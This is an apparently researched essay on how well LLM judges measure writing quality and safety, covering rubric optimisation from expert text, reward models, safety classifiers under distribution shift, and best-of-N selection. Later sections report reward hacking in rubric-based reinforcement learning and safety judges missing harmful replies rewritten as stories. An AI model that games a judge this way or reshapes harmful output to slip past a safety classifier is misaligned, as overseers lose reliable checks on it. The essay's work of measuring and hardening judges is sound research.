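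People often disagreed about brevity. They were not unanimous on any of the 24 explanations, and on average about eight of the 12 agreed. A judge that always sided with the majority would have matched individual people only 67% of the time, so the judges' 58% is not as bad as it looks. But the judges were also much more lenient, failing the explanations on brevity about 10% of the time, compared with about 42% for people. Disagreement over which explanations are too long cannot explain that gap. GPT-5 was similarly lenient with slop, and the judges' tolerance for length resembles GPT-4's tendency to treat more detail as greater clarity. A word count alone would not fix this, because how much is too much depends on what the reader already knows.

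## Whether expert taste can be learned from examples

A judge that accepts long-winded explanations may be unable to tell when a text is too long, or its rubric may give length too little weight. If current rubrics are at fault, developers could fix much of the problem by improving them. But people who recognise good writing often can't say what makes it good, so a better rubric may have to come from examples of experts' work instead of their advice.

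*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at Meta to learn expert taste from examples. The researchers had a model revise the instructions for making rubrics until published expert writing scored higher than models' attempts at the same passages.

### Judges that prefer the AI version

For the main task, the researchers removed one section from a published computer science paper (the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion) and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each served as both writer and judge. A judge with no rubric compared the original and the AI version in both orders and decided which was better. It preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. These percentages fit 33 and 44 wins out of 52, the number of sections the researchers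 used to develop their rubrics. With a sample that small, the lower figure is barely distinguishable from an even split, but the higher one shows a clear preference for the AI version.

Adding a rubric strengthened the preference for the AI version, which then outscored the original every time. GPT-5.6 wrote a general instruction for making rubrics, and a model used it to generate one for each missing section.

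Li and colleagues treat both results as failures because they assume a good judge would put expert writing first. This is reasonable for well-written papers, but readers never compared an original with an AI version in their blind tests. The assumption can also be wrong. In the comparison described earlier, journal editors preferred AI peer reviews to good human ones.

In *on slop 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer ranked human text against a model's rewrites without knowing which was which, and preferred the human text in 90% of cases. An LLM judge preferred it in only 5%. The 90% reflects one person's taste, but a figure as far below chance as 5% means that the judge could distinguish the two kinds of text and favoured the one this reader disliked. A better rubric could plausibly correct that error, though it could do little for a judge that couldn't tell them apart.

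### How the loop rewrites a rubric

Each rubric has four to six criteria, with weights that add up to 1. The judge scores a section from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and software combines the scores:

final score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) × length factor

The length factor is 1 for a section between 88% and 115% of the original's length, and falls to 0 over a further 20%. A model therefore can't gain marks just by writing more.

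The first instruction told a model to base each rubric on the paper's content, and to name the claims, methods and results that a strong section must convey. The researchers then repeated four steps:

1. A model uses the current instruction to generate a rubric for each missing section, without seeing the expert's version.
2. A judge uses the rubric to score the expert's section and a model's section.
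3. Another model, the optimiser, receives the average scores and a list of examples, starting with those where the expert did worst. The list includes the judge's short reasons for its scores.
4. The optimiser rewrites the instruction to raise the experts' scores relative to the model's.

The optimiser had to do this "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". It never saw the sections themselves or any results from the held-out papers. A length limit also forced it to merge criteria instead of adding a new one for every mistake.

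Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 generated the rubrics, wrote the competing sections and judged the results, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was the optimiser. They worked on 32 sections from eight papers, and the researchers checked each new instruction on 20 sections from five others. On those held-out sections, the experts' average score minus the model's average rose from −4.2 to +2.76. It became positive in the fourth of seven rounds and peaked in the fifth. The experts' average rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. (Those final averages differ by only 2.3, so they probably come from a round after the peak.)

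Microsoft's fine-tuning had spread judges' scores further apart without bringing them closer to people's, but a wider spread alone could not have changed the gap here from negative to positive. Muse Spark was the judge throughout, so its early preference for the AI sections was not a fixed limit of the model. The size of the final gap is less certain because it comes from only five papers and is the best result from seven rounds on the same 20 sections.

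### What the rewritten rubrics reward

The early rubrics were long checklists of a paper's content. A model could satisfy them by turning each section into a summary of the whole paper. The experts lost marks for details they had deliberately left out.

The rewritten instruction gives the most weight, 0.35 to 0.40, to whether a section sticks to its purpose. For example, an introduction should explain the problem and sketch the contribution but leave out the model's design. Selecting the right material gets 0.25 to 0.30, conciseness 0.15 to 0.20, and precision about the details that do belong 0.10 to 0.15. A single minor detail in the wrong section limits the score on the first criterion to 5, and the instruction says to penalize it again under selection.

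Suppose the four weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A model writes a fluent, accurate conclusion that repeats one exact result from an earlier section. It scores 5 on the first two criteria and 9 on the others:

0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 9 = 6.2

The expert's conclusion is plainer but stays within its limits. It scores 10 on the first criterion and 7 on the rest:

0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.2

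A checklist of the paper's results would probably have put the model first. The new rubric rewards one kind of subtlety, which is leaving things out, by listing what doesn't belong. A rubric for the phone company's letters could likewise deduct marks for announcing good news to a bereaved customer.

Some of the new rules, however, are too strict to describe good writing in general. The instruction bans methods from abstracts, along with any results more exact than broad gains. Many readers want to learn from an abstract what the researchers did and how large the effect was. If models put too many numbers in their abstracts, banning numbers will widen the gap between experts and models, even though a good abstract may need one or two.

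### Rubrics still need a capable judge

The researchers repeated the process for stories and Wikipedia articles, then had four models apply the resulting rubrics. The table shows how much higher the experts' average score was than Muse Spark's under the rubrics Kimi optimised.

| Judge | Paper sections | Stories | Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | +1.65 | +4.52 | +2.64 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +2.76 | +2.77 | +1.07 |
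| Qwen3.8 (2.4 trillion weights) | +1.95 | +2.22 | +1.10 |
| Qwen3.5 (27 billion weights) | +2.15 | −0.80 | −1.16 |

The three stronger judges all put the experts ahead, so the rubrics do not depend on the quirks of one judge. The smallest judge also succeeded on paper sections but preferred the AI versions of stories and Wikipedia articles, probably because the rules for papers are easy to check. Even a weak model can detect that a related-work section mentions the paper's own method, but may not be able to tell whether a paragraph fits a novelist's voice. Optimisation seems to have turned some expert taste in papers into simple rules, while the story rubrics still left much to the judge.

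Stories also had less to correct. Before optimisation, the experts were 0.16 points ahead on held-out stories but 4.2 points behind on papers.

### Training a writer on the rubrics

Li and colleagues next used the rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B as a writer through reinforcement learning. The model writes several versions of a text and becomes more likely to produce ones like those that score well.

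A model can learn to satisfy one rubric without becoming a better writer. The researchers therefore made three sets of paper rubrics, each targeting the faults that remained in the latest version of the model. They trained on the first two sets and kept the third for testing. GPT-5.6, which was not the judge during training, scored the results on a scale where the expert's section gets 10. A model's overall score is the lowest of its three scores.

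| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| After training on the first set | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| After training on both sets | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 8.5 |

The trained model scored 9.6 overall, the highest of any AI writer tested. But it beat Opus 5.5 only because Opus did worse on the first rubrics, which the trained model had practised on. They tied on the third set, which neither had practised on. The trained model's rise from 8.4 to 9.6 on that set is better evidence of real improvement than its overall lead.

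After the model was trained on the first set of rubrics alone, its score on the second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0, and its score on the third didn't change. The drop was partly because the researchers had designed the second set to expose the faults of that version of the model.

In the full results, eight of the ten AI writers also scored above the human experts on the second rubrics. Rubrics that separate experts from one model may therefore describe that model's faults more than they describe expert writing.

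In the story task, the model wrote continuations of about 300 words for novels by Nobel and Pulitzer winners. Its score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, above Claude Opus 5's 6.8. On Wikipedia articles, its score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9. Each task used the same rubrics for training and testing, so neither has an equivalent of the third set of rubrics used for papers. The researchers attribute the Wikipedia result partly to the judge used in training. Another possible cause is that a mid-sized model lacks knowledge of little-read subjects, which training on style would not fix.

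The researchers also read texts from the trained and untrained models and chose between them, without knowing which model had written each. They preferred the trained model 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers, and 19 times to 1 on stories. Chance would rarely produce results so one-sided. A preference for human writing can't explain them either, because AI wrote both versions. These comparisons are the best evidence that the rubrics reward something readers value.

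But all the readers had helped to develop the method and knew what it rewarded. They could probably recognise the trained model's stories, because the sentences averaged 27 words, up from 13 before training. Beating an untrained mid-sized model also doesn't show that the trained model writes nearly as well as an expert.

The long sentences also show a weakness in the story rubrics. The experts' sentences averaged 17 words, and the task was to match the author's style. When the researchers added a separate reward for matching the human text in features such as sentence length and punctuation, the model's average fell to 20 words. Its rubric score stayed at 8.2, although many readers would notice the change in rhythm.

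### Quality or signs of human authorship

In every example used to make the rubrics, a human wrote the better text and a model wrote the worse one. Any feature that distinguishes human from model writing could therefore raise the experts' scores, whether or not it makes the writing better.

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models can tell human prose from AI prose, using 36,427 documents. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon were right 94 to 95% of the time, averaged over four kinds of document. Meta's judges are older and probably less accurate (GPT-5.2, from 2025, scored 75% on a smaller sample), but they could still have used authorship as a shortcut.

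A judge may recognise who wrote a passage. Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of the stories by writers it said it knew well. Meta's researchers removed passages that a model could recite, but a judge might recognise a Nobel laureate's style in a passage it can't recite.

A judge that can recognise human writing may still ignore authorship when it scores. Most criteria in Meta's rewritten instruction concern selection and scope, which matter regardless of who wrote the text. But the instruction also requires the rubric to separate excellent human writing from model completions, and it includes warnings about models' typical habits.

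To test whether the rubrics measure quality, Li and colleagues sorted human papers by how well written they were. The human sections outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points for high-quality papers, 0.95 for medium-quality ones and 0.37 for low-quality ones. If the rubrics detected only whether a human or a model wrote the text, the three gaps should be about the same.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but the rubrics could reward both quality and human authorship. Sections from low-quality papers still beat GPT-5.6's, either because GPT-5.6's were even worse or because human sections received a bonus for sounding human. If that bonus were 0.37 points for every human section, the remaining gaps would be 1.02, 0.58 and 0, which follow the same pattern.

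The researchers measured writing quality, including conciseness and structure, with Muse Spark 1.1, the same model that generated and applied the rubrics during optimisation. The pattern therefore partly shows how consistent the model's judgments are. Ratings from human editors would be much stronger evidence.

Quality is hard to separate from authorship even in experts' own choices. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports that the 28 trained writers in the experiment described earlier tended to reject text flagged by an AI detector, Pangram, when the AI passages came from prompting alone. The odds that they would prefer a passage's writing fell by a factor of about 7.5 as its detector score rose from 0 to 1. Measurable features of style, especially clichés, explained only about 16% of this effect.

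Fine-tuning on an author's books reduced the share of AI passages flagged by the detector Pangram from 97% to 3%, and greatly weakened the link between detection and preference. The writers mostly preferred these fine-tuned passages, so a judge trained to rank the human text first would have disagreed with them on most of those pairs. Human authorship is therefore a useful proxy for quality only where readers still prefer human writing.

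### Learning from experts' edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used experts' corrections instead of their finished work. Professional writers had edited 1,282 AI-written paragraphs, and scores from 1 to 10 recorded the quality before and after. The researchers trained a small reward model on 1,000 of these pairs to choose the better paragraph and predict its score. (Their abstract gives three exact percentages, which Meta's rubric would mark down.)

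They tested it on five sets of paired texts. The table shows how often each system chose the text people had preferred, for three of the sets and on average over all five.

| System | Human or AI text | AI draft or expert's edit | Two human texts | Average of all five sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained reward model | 99.8% | 72.6% | 67.3% | 74.3% |
| Pangram, an AI detector | 100.0% | 56.5% | 47.3% | 65.0% |
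| o3 | 67.7% | 41.4% | 67.5% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 39.5% | 40.3% | 67.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 37.8% | 47.7% | 40.9% |

Pangram, an AI-text detector, has no training in literary taste, but on average it beat every LLM judge that also lacked such training. It did this by choosing human text over AI text, and it performed close to chance when humans wrote both texts. A judge can therefore get a high average by detecting which text is human, so Meta's researchers should report how well their rubrics do on pairs of human texts.

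The trained reward model did much better than Pangram on those pairs, which matched an award-winning author's passage with a student's imitation. But o3 did just as well without that training. The reward model's clearest advantage was in recognising expert edits, although those test pairs came from the same collection as its training data. Excluding the easiest set, which compares human and AI writing, reduces the reward model's overall lead over o3 from 10 points to about 4.

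The researchers then tested the reward model on AI text alone. They produced 100 drafts with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, generated 20 edited versions of each, and had the reward model choose the best. Nine professional writers ranked its choice, the original draft and a randomly chosen edit. The average ranks were 1.58 for the reward model's choice, 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft.

The experts' preferences matched the reward model's in 66% of comparisons overall, and in 72.2% of those where its scores differed by more than one point. An individual expert agreed with the model only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. The model's choices are therefore more trustworthy when the difference between its scores is larger.

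A match of 66% is modest, but the test is fairer than Meta's because the readers were professional writers outside the research team. All three versions came from AI, so the reward model could not succeed just by choosing human writing. In an earlier test, the small reward model reached 81.8% on pairs of longer texts, which also suggests that models can learn some expert preferences from examples.

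An outside test by Shaib and colleagues gives the reward model some further support. Among the texts they had studied for slop, those in which people had marked more faults tended to get lower scores from the model. The correlation was moderate for news articles (0.48 in magnitude) and weak for short answers (0.19).

Chakrabarty and colleagues also retrained their model after adding 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each labelled 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students, each labelled 7.5. The retrained model gave work by 50 award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, and gave writing by language models from brief prompts median scores of 4.8 to 6.6. This shows that the model could extend the pattern to authors it had not seen, but it has the same problem as Meta's rubrics because the added labels were based on who wrote each paragraph rather than readers'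 ratings of it.

### Whether a judge should learn to explain itself

A judge might learn more from experts' reasons than from their choices alone. In the same study, a Llama judge trained only on pairs of paragraphs averaged 57.6%. It reached 70.2% when the training examples came with explanations, and 67.3% when it also had to write its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the training explanations, following a few examples by professional writers.

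However, the small reward model that reached 74.3% wrote no explanations, and Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026) found in *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* that training a judge to reason can make it less reliable. They trained three small models to review stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words on 14 literary criteria. One version of each model learned to write only the final scores and comments, while another learned to write out a reviewer's reasoning first.

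The versions without reasoning completed nearly every report. With reasoning, completion fell to between 85.9% and 90.9%, mostly because the models got stuck repeating themselves. One wrote the same sentence about a story's opening 703 times. About 96% of these loops occurred on three criteria that ask for lists of examples, and narrative pacing was the worst affected. Making Qwen3-8B's output more random cut the share of its reports that looped from 14.5% to 4.5%, but made its scores slightly less accurate.

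The reasoning contained useful information. On reports that the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B completed both with and without reasoning, letting it reason raised its weighted kappa with the training labels by 0.042. But the version trained without reasoning still scored higher across the reports it completed, at 0.524 against 0.495.

These results mainly concern small models and very long reports. The labels also came entirely from other language models, so the study can't show whether reasoning improves a judge's taste. The two studies are compatible, since a model has far fewer chances to get stuck in a short explanation of one paragraph than in 14 detailed reviews of a long story.

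### A test that could settle the question

To find out whether Meta's rubrics measure quality, the researchers would need expert readers who had no part in developing them. They should finalize the rubrics first, then show the readers pairs of texts and have them choose the better text in each pair without knowing who wrote either one. Some pairs should contain two human texts, such as an early draft and the final version of the same section, and others should contain two AI texts.

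The most informative pairs would be those where expert readers prefer an AI text to a human one. Suppose the readers judge 200 pairs, each with one human and one AI text, and prefer the human text in 150. A judge that recognised authorship perfectly and always chose the human text would match them on 75% of pairs, but would be wrong on all 50 where they preferred the AI text. A rubric that measured quality would get most of those 50 right. For pairs of two human texts and pairs of two AI texts, about 200 of each would be enough to distinguish a rubric that matches readers 65% of the time from one that does no better than guessing.

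## How judges perform on outputs unlike the labelled sample

Passing such a test would show only that a rubric works on texts like those in the test. The earlier arithmetic showed that a judge's error rates can change when the mix of outputs changes, but it can't show how much they change in practice. Researchers call a change in the kind of output being judged distribution shift, and they have measured its effects mainly on safety judges, which decide whether a model's reply is harmful.

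### Safety judges close to chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety judges of a kind that usually agrees closely with people in published tests. The researchers gave 100 harmful requests to four models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, both as plain requests and with four methods of getting round a model's refusals. People rated 6,642 of the replies from 1 (refuses) to 5 (fully complies), and the researchers counted replies rated 3 or higher as harmful.

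Of the replies, 1,437, or 22%, were harmful. (The study's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) A judge that called every reply harmless would have been right 78% of the time, so the researchers made a balanced set of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful for every combination of model and prompting method. Guessing would score 50% on this set, and the judges' overall scores included 51%, 54% and 59%.

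Accuracy varied with the model, the prompting method and the request.

| What changed | Measure | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | HarmBench judge's accuracy on replies to plain requests | 45% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 58% (Gemma 27B) |
| Prompting method | JailJudge's AUROC on replies by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Request | Average accuracy of the four judges | about 48% (59 hardest requests) | 70% (41 easiest requests) |

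AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a random harmful reply a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. It doesn't depend on where the judge draws the line between harmful and harmless, so moving the line would not have rescued JailJudge. The 48% is calculated from the study's overall average of 57%, counting every request equally. (One caption gives the average as 53%, which would lower the 48% to about 41%.)

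Two of these judges did far better on a more ordinary sample. In *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), the HarmBench judge agreed with people on 83% of 100 replies, half of them harmful, and Llama Guard 3 agreed on 92%.

Distribution shift probably explains only part of the difference. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled a reply only if another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged it as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which nearly any judge gets right, and left many of the hard cases. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of 800 clear refusals and 55% of 200 replies that another judge has flagged. Its overall accuracy is

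0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 90.2%

The same judge can therefore have a high published accuracy and still be close to chance on flagged replies.

The HarmBench judge scored 45% on replies to plain requests, which also suggests that the filter matters, since judges should have done well on those replies if unusual prompting were the main problem. The 13-point difference between models is better evidence of shift because both models' replies went through the same filter, though it may have let through harder cases from one model than from the other. The study also can't measure how often the judges miss harmful replies that StrongREJECT had passed, because nobody labelled those.

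Still, many uses of a judge depend on the replies it flags. Researchers who test a model's safety often count an attack as successful as soon as a judge flags one reply. Here, 78% of the flagged replies that people checked were harmless, so some attacks that looked successful had mainly produced harmless replies that the judge wrongly flagged.

Asking more judges would not have fixed this, because the judges tended to get the same replies wrong. Each of the four judges was right 51 to 59% of the time overall, but only 17 to 30% of the time when the other three were all wrong. If their errors had been independent, each judge's accuracy would have been the same in both cases.

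### The same content in a different style

Eiras and colleagues isolated the effect of style by having a language model rewrite each of their 100 replies as bullet points, a news report and a story. A person then labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels, and matched them 99 to 100% of the time. The table shows how many of the 50 harmful replies each judge missed.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
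| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The HarmBench judge missed three times as many harmful replies when they read like stories. It was less likely to flag any reply in that style, harmful or not, so it also raised fewer false alarms. Its overall accuracy therefore fell only from 83% to 75%, which largely hid the change.

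This evidence is cleaner than the larger study's, since the harmful content stayed the same and only the style changed. But the sample is small, so WildGuard's five extra misses could partly be luck. All four judges are also specialised models from 2024. Llama Guard 3 hardly missed anything in any style, so not every judge has this weakness.

### New standards and new models

A company may also change its definition of a bad output. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that rewriting the judge's prompt to match a new definition often has little effect. They gave 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, different definitions of an unsafe request. One definition counted any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a neutral question about where to find help. On prompts in four languages, the new definitions should have changed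 more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%, and their accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points.

Deleting the definition changed accuracy by at most two points. This suggests that under the ordinary definition, the judges' agreement with people came mostly from what they had learned in training, so it was little evidence that they were following the prompt. A developer can check for this by removing the rubric and seeing whether agreement falls.

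The judges could follow instructions that didn't clash with their training. Most correctly applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. The judges also changed more than twice as many verdicts when the researchers kept the new definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2". A ban on exclamation marks in the phone company's letters about a death should therefore be easy to enforce. A new definition of warmth may be harder to enforce, because models already have strong habits about warmth.

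A judge can become less accurate when the product's model changes, even if the standard stays the same. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on older models' answers to maths problems, and every judge did worse on answers by newer, stronger models. Some of that drop may be because stronger models make subtler mistakes. A fairer measure is how much better judges did on the newer models' answers when trained on such answers instead. The gain was as much as 7.6 points, but much smaller with some training methods. Maths answers are right or wrong, so the figure may not apply to judging tone or taste.

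### What an overall figure hides

Even when the outputs don't change, an overall agreement figure can hide categories on which a judge is useless. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026) used a language model to sort 30,000 worked answers by how the reasoning had failed, if at all. They then compared two LLM judges' labels on 600 answers.

| Category | Meaning | Answers | Judges agreed |
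| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No failure | Sound reasoning, correct answer | 227 | 90.3% |
| Hollow convergence | Correct answer, incomplete reasoning | 73 | 82.2% |
| Shortcut collapse | Skips necessary steps | 155 | 80.6% |
| Premise hijacking | Reasons correctly from a false assumption | 85 | 38.8% |
| Overcounting | Finds the answer, then continues needlessly | 13 | 7.7% |
| Confidence snowballing | One early error spreads through the rest | 36 | 0% |
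| All | | 600 | 71.3% |

These figures measure agreement between judges, not between judges and people, so the 90.3% doesn't show that the judges were right. But the judges gave different labels in all 36 cases of confidence snowballing, so at least one of them must have been wrong each time.

People seem to find the categories clear. Two human annotators labelled a separate set of 300 answers with a kappa of 0.906, and agreed perfectly on the three categories where the judges did worst. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but vague definitions probably don't explain the 0% result.

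The problem affects one of the study's main findings, that confidence snowballing seemed to fall from 15.8% of one small model's wrong answers to almost none after researchers compressed the model to save memory. That result depends on a label that a second judge never confirmed. Oladri and colleagues treat this category as less certain, but a reader who saw only the 71.3% figure would have no reason to doubt it.

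### Choosing the output with the highest score

Developers often use a judge to pick the best of several drafts. This selection alone makes the chosen drafts differ from the labelled sample, because the drafts that score highest are disproportionately ones the judge overrates.

Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of a draft, Q, plus an error, E. Q and E are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero, so the judge looks perfectly calibrated on a random labelled sample. If the judge picks the highest-scoring of five drafts, that draft's score will be 1.64 above the mean on average. Half of that lead is quality and half is error, so the judge overrates its choice by an average of 0.82. With 100 drafts, the average overrating rises to 1.77.

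Choosing this way still improves quality here. In general, the expected improvement, in standard deviations of quality, is

gain = r × m

where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and quality, and m is how far the best of that many drafts would typically exceed the average (1.16 for five drafts). A perfect judge has an r of 1, so r is also the share of the possible gain that a judge achieves. If r is negative, choosing the highest score gives a worse result than choosing at random.

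Something similar happened to the LessWrong writer mentioned earlier, whose blind choices between human text and a model's rewrites were nearly the opposite of an LLM judge's. The writer took a paragraph that a reader had found sloppy, reduced it to bullet points, had a model write five new versions and asked the judge to pick the best. The writer thought the winning version was worse than the original.

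This was only one paragraph, but the blind choices suggest that the judge favours the style the writer wanted to remove. If so, more drafts give it more chances to pick that style. The writer also points out that choosing the draft the judge ranks last wouldn't reliably work, because a draft can rank last for a real fault, such as incoherence.

When a judge is used to choose between responses to the same request, the relevant r is the correlation among those responses, which can be much lower than the figure developers usually report. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 requests. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 across all responses, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same request. Much of the overall agreement came from differences in response quality between requests,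 which don't help to choose between responses to one request.

Choosing the response that GPT-5 scored higher achieved 21% of the possible gain over a random choice, close to the 27% that the formula predicts and well below the 47% that a developer might have expected. Ties were part of the problem, because GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in two-thirds of the pairs. In a test with two responses per request, asking GPT-5 which was better raised the share of the gain from 21% to 61%, though some deliberately bad responses made that test easier. The reference scores came with the dataset rather than from a new panel of experts, so the study is better evidence of how to measure a judge than of expert taste.

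### Training a model on a judge's scores

Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times, and the model gradually learns to write what the judge overrates. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tracked this using medical and science questions. A judge scored each response against a list of criteria during training, and a panel of three stronger models checked the results.

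Before training, GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of two judges, agreed with the three-model panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. Among the criteria it newly marked as met as training went on, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, which had agreed with the panel 92% of the time, that share stayed between 15% and 28% without rising, so a better judge prevents much of this error.

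Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward bad writing if the rubric is incomplete. After a model was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, the trained model's responses gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

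About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, which puts subtle responses at a disadvantage. The panel consists of models rather than people, so its preferences don't prove quality. However, LLM judges usually favour longer answers, so the panel's preference for shorter ones here is more convincing than a preference for longer ones would have been.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Rubric Dropout*. On medical questions, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% and then fell. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Strictness alone could explain why the stronger judge gave lower scores, but not why its scores fell while the other judge's rose.

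Models can still learn to exploit a judge that is highly accurate on a fixed sample when they are trained against it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that models learned to exploit a 97.9% accurate judge in all three training runs, but a 93.3% accurate judge in only one of three.

### What better tests can restore

Supporters of LLM judges can reply that fairly simple tests exposed most of these failures, and that developers can run the same tests before relying on a judge. Rewriting a labelled sample in several styles, as Eiras and colleagues did, requires few new labels because the harmful content stays the same. The phone company could do this with its labelled letters, but it would need new labels for tone because rewriting changes the tone.

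*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers two new test sets. One keeps only the 41 requests whose replies were easiest to judge, which raises average accuracy to 70%. This makes comparisons between models more reliable, but it leaves out the hard cases and does not improve the judges. The researchers also chose the 41 requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new replies may be lower. The other set contains 971 replies that at most one of the four judges got right. It can show whether a new judge avoids the errors those judges shared.

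The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged replies to a request before concluding that a model has complied. If each flagged reply has a 22% chance of being harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N is harmful is 1 − 0.78ᴺ, which is 71% for five replies and 92% for ten. But a judge may make the same mistake about every reply to a request, so ten flags are weaker evidence than this suggests.

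*Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on satisfying the same ones. On science questions, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by up to 7 points, but that score still fell more than 16 points from its peak. Meta's researchers dealt with the same problem by writing new rubrics after each round of training for the faults that remained.

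The LessWrong writer had more success with repeated, narrower checks. One program counted known signs of AI style, and each LLM critic on a panel looked for one kind of faulty thinking. A model revised the text until the counts fell, usually over about six rounds. In a blind test on 40 new paragraphs, the writer clearly preferred the results to a model's single rewrite, and chose them over the human originals about half the time. The writer had designed the checks and recognised some of the originals, so other readers might be harder to please. The month's experiments cost about $300, which is a lot for a few paragraphs but not for a company's standard letters.

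A company that uses a judge to choose between drafts should also have its experts label some of the drafts the judge chose. A random sample of all drafts would mostly contain drafts that nobody will send, and would understate how much the judge overrates the ones customers receive.

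## What expert readers notice that judges miss

Experts are most worth paying to read the drafts a judge has chosen if they notice faults that the rubric leaves out. They sometimes object to a text before they can say what is wrong with it. If those objections are usually right, experts are noticing faults that no rubric yet covers, and a judge working from a rubric will miss them.

### Coverage and agreement

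A judge can miss an expert's point because the rubric doesn't mention it, or because the judge applies the relevant criterion and reaches a different verdict. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures these separately. Coverage is the share of experts' points that at least one rubric item addresses. Agreement, in this study, is the percentage of covered points on which the judge's verdict matches the expert's. A developer can raise coverage by adding criteria, but low agreement means the judge applies its existing criteria differently from the expert.

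Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and stated the conditions for a successful follow-up. A language model drafted rubrics from those conditions, and the scientists corrected them. AI agents then did the research and wrote the papers, which GPT-6 Astra judged against the rubrics.

To check the judge, the researchers gave the original authors three AI papers for each of their own. The researchers asked whether each AI paper met the goal, what major weaknesses a reviewer would raise, and whether it came close to the quality and impact of the author's own paper. They then split the answers into 247 separate points. The last row of the table combines the two pooled figures above it.

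| | Meeting the stated goal | Major weaknesses | Scientific quality and impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts' points | 41 | 133 | 73 |
| Coverage, averaged by paper | 100% | 97% | 89% |
| Agreement, averaged by paper | 100% | 80% | 69% |
| Coverage, all points pooled | 100% | 94% | 75% |
| Agreement, all points pooled | 100% | 83% | 64% |
| Covered and matched, all points pooled | 100% | 78% | 48% |

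The scientists stated their conditions before they saw any AI papers, and the rubrics still covered everything they later said about the goal, which is good evidence that experts can write down part of their standard in advance. The perfect agreement is less impressive because none of the study's 135 AI papers met every condition, so a judge that rejected every paper without reading it might have done nearly as well.

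The judge missed 38 of the 73 points on quality and impact. The rubrics omitted 18 of them, and the judge disagreed with the scientist on the other 20. Adding the 18 to the rubrics would fix less than half of the misses, even if the judge then got them all right.

One scientist complained that a paper did not "take the reader's hand and walk them through the findings", and so told no story. This complaint is hard to turn into a rubric item. At least one of the study's rubrics has the judge assess whether the paper reads like a journal-quality contribution in structure and prose, but a judge could answer yes for a tidy paper that tells no story.

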